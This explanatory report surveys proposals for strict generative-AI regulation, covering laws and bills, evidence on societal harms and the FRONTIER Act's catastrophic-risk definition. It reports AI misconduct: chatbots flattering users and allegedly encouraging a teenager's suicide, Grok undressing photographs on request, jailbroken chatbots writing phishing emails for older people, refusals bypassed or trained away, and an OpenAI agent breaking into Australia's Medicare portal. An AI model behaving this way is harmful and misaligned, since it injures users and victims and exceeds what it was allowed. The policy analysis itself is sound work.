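# Strict regulation of generative AI: what it would need to cover to prevent harm to society

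## Generative AI and what strict regulation of it means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to instructions. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Every such product runs on a model, a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers write. ChatGPT's model is general-purpose, meaning that people can adapt it to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

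Since 2022, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have asked for binding rules on how firms build and release generative AI systems. People often call such rules "strict", by which they may mean that the rules apply before a model reaches the public, that companies cannot escape them, or that they cover many harms. A law can do one of these things without doing the others. This section starts with the stages of a model's life because regulators can act on something different at each stage.

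### How a model comes into being

A developer, the organisation that trains the model, begins by gathering text, images and code from the public web, licensing more from publishers and other owners, and filtering out what it does not want. These choices affect what the model can do. For example, a model trained without detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses will probably be less able to explain how to make such viruses.

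In the next and largest round of training, the developer runs the data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, often in a cloud company's data centre, for weeks or months. A language model is trained to predict text. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment of a word that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the fragment that did come next, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The model acquires skills in areas such as chemistry or breaking into computers as by-products of learning to predict text. The developer doesn't program these in, and finds out about them by testing.

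At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In further training, the developer's staff and contractors write sample answers and rate the model's answers. The developer also rewards the model for solving problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks, and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training mostly changes the model's behaviour and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so users keep finding wordings that get round it.

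The developer's employees then usually start using the new model internally, often to write code and to help build its successor, while the public does not know about it. A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover this period.

Developers release models in one of two ways. Most leading American developers offer their best models as online services. They keep the weights on machines they control and users send in requests, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights for download. Anyone can then run the model, and anyone with modest skill can retrain it, including to stop it from refusing requests. Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a survey of the options open to governments, concluded that companies and governments can do little to control a model's effects once its weights are published.

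A model that runs as a service also keeps changing after release. The developer issues new versions, sometimes under the old name, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser or to a company's files, so the product an evaluator tested in January may differ in important ways from the one on sale in June.

Finally, other firms build on the model. A deployer is an organisation that offers or uses a product built on a model, whether or not it trained that model. A bank that puts a customer-service chatbot on top of OpenAI's model is a deployer. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT, it is both developer and deployer. Some deployers retrain the model on their own data, which can alter its behaviour in ways the developer never tested. This split makes a law harder to draft, because the developer sees little of what the bank does with the model and the bank knows little about how the model was made.

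### Kinds of rule, from promise to prohibition

The Stanford survey placed countries on a spectrum from the laissez-faire United States to China, with its command-and-control regulation. The European Union, where government and companies work out the rules together, fell in between. The spectrum was a fair summary in 2024, but it is less useful for comparing individual laws. Ranking types of rules from least to most forceful works better for that.

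The least strict arrangement is a voluntary promise by a company. In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included promises to assess severe risks and publish how they would handle them. No authority can punish a signatory that falls short, and several seem to have fallen short. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a tracker in which Anthropic scored highest with a B– and the other leading developers received a C or worse.

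Disclosure comes next, where the company must tell the public or the government what it does but keeps much of the choice about what to do. California's SB 53 is largely a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is their written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. They must also disclose whether they used an outside audit, but the law doesn't require one.

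A law on the third rung requires precautions. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and secure the models against theft.

Under approval regulation, also called licensing, a company may not release a model until an authority agrees. Under less strict forms of regulation, it may release the model unless somebody stops it. A government can therefore have the power to block models without running a licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find such a power in all three of the main bills before the US Congress, but only one of them, the MONITOR Act, creates a full licensing regime. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, a company can release its model before the regulator uses a power to block it, whereas under licensing the company has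 to wait for approval.

The strictest form of regulation is prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A rule's formal strictness is only a rough guide to its effect. If an authority grants every application, its licensing system requires little more than paperwork from applicants, and a compulsory audit by a critical auditor may change a company's conduct more. Most laws also combine measures with different levels of strictness.

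A second distinction, separate from the ladder, is whether a rule acts before harm (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. An *ex ante* rule would have required the developer to test the model's hacking ability before release. *Ex post* rules would require the developer to report the incident, pay a fine or compensate the hospital.

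When rules apply after harm, the regulator or court knows what happened, whereas rules that apply beforehand depend on forecasts. According to the Stanford survey, governments may stifle the technology if they act against every hypothetical risk and may lose their chance to steer it if they wait, and most of the expertise is inside the companies. Waiting for harm works badly, however, when money cannot repair the damage, victims cannot trace it to a model, or the compensation owed exceeds what the company could pay. The two kinds of rules also overlap, since the prospect of a lawsuit makes a company more careful beforehand, and an incident report follows one failure in order to prevent the next.

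### Three scales of strictness

These distinctions allow a more exact meaning for "strict". A law has a position on each of three scales.

- **How early it applies.** The earliest rules begin before or during training. Later starting points are internal use, public release, the period after release, and the moment when harm has occurred.
- **How binding it is.** This is the ladder from promise to prohibition, together with the penalties and the staff that stand behind each rung.
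- **How many harms it covers.** A narrow law deals only with disasters. A broad one adds such things as large-scale manipulation, discrimination or injury to a single person.

Illinois's SB 315 is strict on the second scale but lax on the third. It requires developers to undergo outside audits, which California and New York considered but dropped from their own laws. But it focuses on catastrophic harms, with a threshold of roughly 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a chatbot that leads one teenager to suicide falls far below it.

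The EU AI Act is close to the reverse. CSIS points out that it counts a single death as a serious incident and also covers violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. Yet the Act lets developers evaluate their own models. An accompanying code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, but signing it is voluntary. Which of the two laws is stricter depends on which harms one has in mind and how far one trusts companies to test themselves.

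A law's position on the first scale can likewise differ from its position on the second. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a high rung, applies at release. The SAFE AI Act, a rival proposal, would have government evaluators test models before the company's own staff use them, so it applies earlier in the model's life.

### How the demand for strict rules arose

Calls for strong measures came within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Prominent AI researchers signed it, but no major developer paused. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing system. By the end of the year President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted the first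 international summit on the subject, and European negotiators were adding rules for general-purpose models to an AI Act originally designed around particular uses.

This movement then stalled in the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an ambitious state bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In 2025 the new Trump administration set out to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", in the words of its AI Action Plan, and a December executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. States kept passing laws, though more modest ones. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

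That lesson rests on events up to June 2026, and attitudes in Washington had begun to change in April. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced a model called Mythos but restricted access because the model could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate afterwards, most visible among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The White House briefly considered requiring government review of new models, but the order it issued in June made review voluntary. The government did, however, use export controls that month to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models.

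Pressure also came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, which cites the statement in support of a bill to monitor self-improving AI. In September current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products might threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) traces several bipartisan efforts to the following week, including a push for a compulsory "kill switch". Only months earlier, CSIS had judged that the kill switch idea had lost its support in the states.

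New bills do not reliably become law, however. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### The main laws and bills

| Law or bill | Place | Status on 6 December 2026 | In one line |
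|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | In force since 2024; duties start in stages | Sorts AI uses by risk and adds duties for general-purpose models |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | China | In force since August 2023 | Makes firms that offer generative AI to the public answer for its content |
| SB 53 | California | In force; signed September 2025 | Large developers must publish plans for catastrophic risks |
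| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025; later amended | Similar to SB 53, with its own deadlines for incident reports |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Legislature passed it by June 2026 | Similar to SB 53, plus compulsory outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act | US Congress | Introduced July 2026; a cosponsor released a summary of a revision in November; not law | Independent verifiers and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards |
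| MONITOR Act | US Congress | Announced for introduction on 3 December 2026; not law | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | US Congress | Discussion draft; not law | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and broad liability |

CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* both report that the Illinois bill passed, but neither reports that the governor signed it. The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its aim as replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

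The revision, like the other two federal proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place, so what the states do will matter even if Congress acts. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences well beyond the state. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three federal texts, has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

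## Harms to people and to society that rules try to prevent

The EU AI Act covers harm to a single person, while Illinois's SB 315 concentrates on disasters. Which approach a law should take depends on what harm generative AI causes and whether a rule about models could have prevented it. Generative AI has already been used to make fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, and people have lost jobs to it. Many people who want strict rules want them to cover these harms as well as mass casualties and a lasting loss of control over AI systems, which are so far forecasts.

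Legislators can compare such different harms by asking four questions: how well the harm has been measured, how much of it the model causes, at what stage of the model's life it could have been prevented, and who could have prevented it. They need all four answers. Nobody can tell whether a law works if the harm it targets can't be measured. Even a perfect rule about models would remove only a tenth of a harm if models cause only that much of it. A legal duty also does little good if it falls on a company that cannot see the problem.

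The hardest question is how much of the harm AI causes. A fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot this year may have written them by hand last year, so the chatbot's share is only the damage beyond what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. A randomised trial comes closest to measuring this, because researchers decide by lot who gets the AI and then compare the groups. They can do this with tutoring software but not with blackmail, so for many harms there are only counts. A count can show that a harm is common, but not how much a stricter law would reduce it.

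### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, recording or video of something that never happened. For sexual images of children, the best regular count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts find such material online and work to have it taken down. They found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% in the title compares six months with twelve, so it understates the rise; the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

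A British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered an image of them to make it sexual, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the figures. That was already more than the 397 reports in the whole previous year. This may be the more informative figure, because each report comes from an identifiable victim.

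Neither figure measures how common the abuse is. Analysts count what they find and what people send them, so better searching raises the total, and most victims probably never report anything. The 6,310 figure also excludes video.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress people on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so it could not say how many of the adults had consented.

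Generative models contribute a large share of this harm, because making such fakes with photo-editing software took skill and time that few schoolchildren had. The harm can also be reduced at many points. Developers can keep abuse images out of training data; in 2023, Stanford's Internet Observatory found known ones in a public dataset for image generators. They can also test before release whether a model will undress a stranger in a photograph. Deployers can block such requests, as X did for images of real people in mid-January, after governments had intervened. App stores can refuse "nudify" apps. These measures are much weaker against open-weight models, which offenders can retrain at home. Once a model has been downloaded, it is mainly police and the sites hosting the images or altered models that can still act. Campaigners say regulation is struggling to keep pace (Milmo, 2026, *Rapid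 rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog*).

### Self-harm and emotional dependence

Chatbots can also harm their users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If so, the company had the information it needed to intervene, which testing the model before release could not have provided.

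Single cases cannot show how common such harm is. OpenAI published the largest count in October 2025, using its own classifiers on its own users' conversations. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. But roughly one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with this many users would have many who are suicidal, even if it helped all of them.

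The strongest trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, through text or one of two voices and with different topics of conversation. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of having one.

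Legislators worry most about minors, but the evidence on them is mainly of exposure. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for conversation or as a friend. Nobody has run a long trial on vulnerable teenagers, and an ethics committee would probably not allow one, so legislators who wait for that standard of proof are unlikely to get it.

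Much of the prevention has to happen in the product, where the deployer can check ages, notice a conversation getting worse over weeks, and bring in a parent or a crisis line. Training matters too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testing for flattery before release could have caught the problem.

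### Fraud and political persuasion

Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, a third more than the year before. This is a good official count of fraud, but it is a poor measure of how much fraud involves AI, because the centre sorts losses by type of scheme and victims seldom know whether AI wrote the message.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link, and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked. No comparison group received emails written by human fraudsters, so the trial shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that work, but not that theirs work better. AI's larger effect may be to make fraud cheaper. A gang that once needed fluent English speakers can now write to thousands of people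 individually, or clone a grandchild's voice.

A developer can train a model to refuse obvious requests for help with fraud. But a phishing email looks just like a real message from a bank, and a request to write one may come from a bank's own security team testing its staff. Whoever transfers the money has more information than the developer. A bank, for example, can see that an 80-year-old is sending her savings to a new account, and can delay the payment whether or not AI wrote the email that prompted it.

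The evidence on political persuasion is better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models shifted opinions. Further training for persuasiveness raised the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

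A model's persuasive power comes largely from training done after pretraining, rather than from its size, and a campaign could apply that training to a small open-weight model. A compute threshold (a rule that applies above a given amount of training computation) could miss such a model. The experiments cannot show how elections would go, because the participants were paid to talk politics with a chatbot, and the voters a campaign most wants to reach may well close the chat.

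### Privacy and discrimination

There is almost no data on how often generative AI harms people's privacy, only evidence of practices that could lead to harm. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy documents of six large American developers. All six appeared to use customers' conversations for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Such documents do not show how often a model has revealed one person's private information to another, and victims would be unlikely to find out. Developers can prevent this harm early, when they choose what data to collect. Deleting a person's data from a finished model is much harder, because the data are not stored in any particular place among the weights.

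Researchers can measure discrimination precisely by changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Among candidates with equal qualifications, the models gave women higher scores and black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that this would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. This was a simulation, and real recruiters may ignore the scores or add biases of their own.

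A difference that small is invisible in any single case, so a rejected applicant could never detect it. A tester with thousands of paired résumés can find it in an afternoon, before the model is released, and the deployer can repeat the test on its own vacancies. A rule about models could therefore reduce this harm.

### Damage to learning

The best experiments have been in education, but their results are also the most confusing. Researchers report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely students' scores vary. A gain of about 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to around the 60th percentile.

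Three trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict one another.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763, in 48 classrooms | Remedial maths pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379, with 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How they met the tutor | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it | One click away during maths practice | Optional, on the course website |
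| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths | −0.37 SD in grades, among sections of the same course |

The Sierra Leone result comes from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google was testing its own product, although it registered its study plan in advance, and an outside firm set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

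*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the median pupil in a Tennessee trial sent the AI tutor no messages on two thirds of practice days. Pupils used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Their gains were about what the same practice software produces without AI. Many pupils in the control group used other maths software, so the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect.

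Opponents of classroom AI will quote the university trial by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, though the evidence for it was weaker. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. If use of the tutor caused the whole 0.37 SD loss, each user would have lost about 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or 2.5 SD. It is not believable that the tutor did that much harm, since a loss of that size would drop an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Either access did harm by some other route or, more likely, thirty instructors were too few to even out differences in teaching and grading.

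Differences in who used the tutor and how they used it explain much of the conflict. In a 2025 trial that Oreopoulos and Low cite, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in unaided exams, while a version that only gave guidance avoided this harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let about half of 211 undergraduates use AI, mostly ordinary ChatGPT, while they studied a new topic for 35 minutes. A week later, these students still scored 0.21 SD higher without help, but those who had used the chatbot to write their essays kept no advantage in their unaided essays. That group was very small, and its members chose to work that way.

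*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which instructors got help building whatever they thought would suit their own classes. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, but the trial was too small to tell which designs worked. Teachers' own use of AI can also backfire. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial in which it weakened pupils' motivation.

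The model itself seems to cause rather little of the harm to learning, and the setting in which students use it much more. A developer can offer a mode that withholds answers, but a student facing a deadline will switch to a chatbot that gives them. Schools, unlike developers, can change how students are graded. In *What's Old Is New*, a 2026 study of a university probability course, staff stopped grading homework for some students and graded them on weekly small-group tutorials instead. Those students learned more, and copying homework from a chatbot no longer earned them credit.

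### Loss of work

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs have counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has run 319,000 jobs ahead of the wider construction trend since 2022. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains why subtracting one figure from the other does not show whether AI has created more jobs than it has eliminated. The layoff figure includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, not a headcount, and the work ends when the building is finished. The construction jobs also go to different people, such as electricians in Louisiana rather than laid-off graphic designers.

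The layoff count has another weakness. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a similar tally, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less able to replace people in those months, so the tally probably follows what companies find convenient to tell investors at least as closely as it follows the technology. Goldman has not shown how it counts either, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

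Employment data avoid that problem, but the cause is again uncertain. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than double the average of about 5,000 that its layoff count implies. Faisal also cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below the expected level. Such estimates assume that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved together without AI. But employment among programmers and customer-service staff may have fallen for other reasons, such as the end of a hiring boom. In August, Goldman's analysts described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

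Losing a job to AI can harm a worker for as long as a decade, even if early displacement is small in the national statistics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, with job searches about five weeks longer.

### When every single use is lawful

Job loss is also the hardest harm to write a law against. Suppose an insurer with 300 people on its helpline buys a chatbot, and over the next year 40 of them leave and the insurer replaces none. It has broken no law, the chatbot works as advertised and customers wait less. American law makes large employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but the insurer has laid off nobody. If a thousand companies do the same, 40,000 jobs disappear, and the young people who would have filled them find fewer openings everywhere at once.

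The usual legal tools don't work for these job losses. There was no incident to report. A graduate who wanted to sue could not show which of the 40,000 posts she would have got, or that anybody wronged her. A test before release can measure how well the model answers questions about insurance, but the number of jobs lost also depends on how many companies buy it, at what price, and whether cheaper service brings in more customers.

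Environmental law faces a similar problem, since no single car makes a city's air dangerous, and it responds by limiting what each car may emit. That works because a thousand cars emit a thousand times as much as one. The harm from job losses does not grow in proportion this way. Staff who lose their jobs when one insurer automates can go to a competitor, but not if all insurers automate in the same year. The harm from one purchase therefore depends on what everybody else buys, and no regulator could quantify it. Cheating on schoolwork follows the same pattern. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay mostly harms himself, but when most of the class does it, employers stop trusting the grades and the honest students lose as well.

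Biased hiring scores and job loss are both harms that appear only in aggregate, but their causes differ in a way that matters for the law. Biased scores come from a fault in the model that a tester can find and a developer can reduce. A chatbot displaces people because it does the work well, so a developer could prevent job loss only by making the product worse.

### Regulate the model, or everything around it?

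There is still a case for regulating the model itself. A handful of developers make the leading models, while millions of employers and schools use them, so the developers are easier to monitor. The timing of a release also affects how many workers have to adjust at once. And only developers know which tasks people in each occupation hand over to their models.

This is a strong argument for disclosure. If developers had to publish usage figures, labour ministries would not need to rely on what companies tell their investors, and the rule would cost little. The argument for holding a model back is much weaker, because the capabilities that let a model replace a junior copywriter also help a small charity write grant applications. A safety regulator has neither the expertise nor the mandate to decide which occupations should survive. Release alone also does not determine how quickly workplaces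 adopt AI. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, a quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to the census survey that Lichtenberg cites.

Governments can use labour and tax policy to reduce the harm from job loss without establishing what caused it. Unemployment insurance pays a dismissed designer whether she lost her job to a chatbot, a recession or a bad manager. Tax policy can change how attractive automation is to employers. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5% and equipment and software at about 5%. A company may then automate a job even when the machine is no more productive than the worker. A government could narrow that tax gap without defining AI. The political weakness of this approach is that it needs new money and legislation, which may arrive years after the jobs have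 gone.

### Resilience, and its limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalise this line of thought. They accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly it affects society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They therefore disagree both with those who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with those who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to resist the technology.

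Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find new drugs quickly, but sceptics reply that clinical trials will still take years. For Kapoor and colleagues, the next step is to find out whether trials could become faster and remain safe. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so defences that depend on keeping them from malicious users will eventually fail. They therefore emphasise resilience, society's ability to absorb misuse and disruption, which they call the most neglected defence. This would include measures such as exams that a chatbot cannot take for a student and bank checks on unusual payments.

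This fits the evidence on learning and fraud well, but there are objections from two directions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may differ so much from past technologies that governing it and making it safe are urgent. If so, institutions that adapt over decades will adapt too late. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, is sympathetic to the argument but grants that organisations that redesign themselves hastily sometimes break controls they later wish they had kept.

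A more practical objection is that the cost of adapting falls on people other than the AI company. When a school rewrites its exams because of ChatGPT, the school bears the cost and OpenAI keeps the subscription revenue. Some harms also can't be adapted to. A 12-year-old whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her would have been helped more by software that refused to make it than by a more resilient society. Kapoor and colleagues could accept this, since they want a broad range of defences and concede that slowing change can provide valuable time. Their argument gives legislators a reason to ask, for each harm, whether the model is the right place to intervene.

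The table applies that test. Bold type marks the place where prevention looks most promising on present evidence.

| Harm | Developer, before release | Deployer, in the product | Others, after release | Policy outside AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery | **Filter training data; test for undressing and abuse** | **Block requests** | Remove images; prosecute offenders | Support for victims |
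| Self-harm and dependence | Test for flattery and for answers to people in crisis | **Check ages; detect distress; call in help** | Investigate deaths | Mental health care |
| Fraud | Train the model to refuse obvious requests | Watch for bulk misuse | **Banks delay suspect payments** | Policing |
| Political persuasion | Test persuasiveness and accuracy | Restrict covert campaigns | Trace organised campaigns | Election and campaign-finance law |
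| Privacy | **Limit what goes into training** | Keep less; ask for consent | Investigate leaks | General data protection law |
| Discrimination | Test with paired cases | **Test again on the actual decision** | Audit outcomes | Equality law |
| Damage to learning | Offer a mode that withholds answers | Make that mode the default in schools | Monitor results | **Reform teaching and exams** |
| Loss of work | Publish usage data | Give notice of automation | Track employment | **Unemployment insurance, retraining, tax** |

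## Catastrophic risk and how laws define it

Most American bills on frontier AI deal with catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage. The exact wording matters because most of a developer's duties, and most of the government's powers to intervene, cover only risks that meet the definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Obernolte and Trahan in July, has a detailed definition similar to those in the state laws.

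### The FRONTIER Act's definition, clause by clause

The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk", so it can apply before anyone has been hurt. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must stand to contribute materially to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. The definition therefore covers internal use and the storage of model weights that could be stolen, as well as public release.

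Under the bill, the harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough. Property includes intangible property, such as software, but not the value of shares. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices. Even a lasting crash would not count as damage under the bill if only shareholders lost money.

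All of the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available towards making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

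The bill then excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. This last exclusion mostly repeats the earlier requirement.

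Under the bill, independent verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so a verifier could weigh gains to a company's customers against deaths among people who never used the model. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers depend on an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a risk can be present while the harm is still years away, so this condition may restrain the Secretary less than the word "imminent" suggests.

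The revised bill may use a different definition. Trahan's November summary came out before the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks later, Hashim and colleagues compared the revision with competing proposals and mentioned no change to the definition, but their comparison is short.

State legislators arrived at similar wording by narrowing an earlier attempt, California's vetoed SB 1047. That bill covered damage of $500 million or more and an open-ended category of grave harm to public safety and security, which CSIS found that later bills dropped. Legislators also widened the definitions in other ways, lowering the usual threshold from 100 deaths to 50 and adding loss of control. California, New York and Illinois have now all enacted laws of this type, including Illinois's SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

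### Four hard cases

Suppose first that 200 people kill themselves over a year after long conversations with one chatbot, whose model is large enough to count as a frontier model. The deaths are four times the threshold, but they happened on different days in different homes, and the bill requires a single incident. The bill does not define "incident", so a lawyer might succeed in arguing that it was the release of one faulty update, like the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The case would still fail, because the chatbot did nothing on the bill's list of conduct. It did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control. Urging someone to commit suicide can be a crime, and a Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for it in 2017, but the bill lists murder, not manslaughter.

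The Medicare breach is closer to the legal threshold for catastrophic risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

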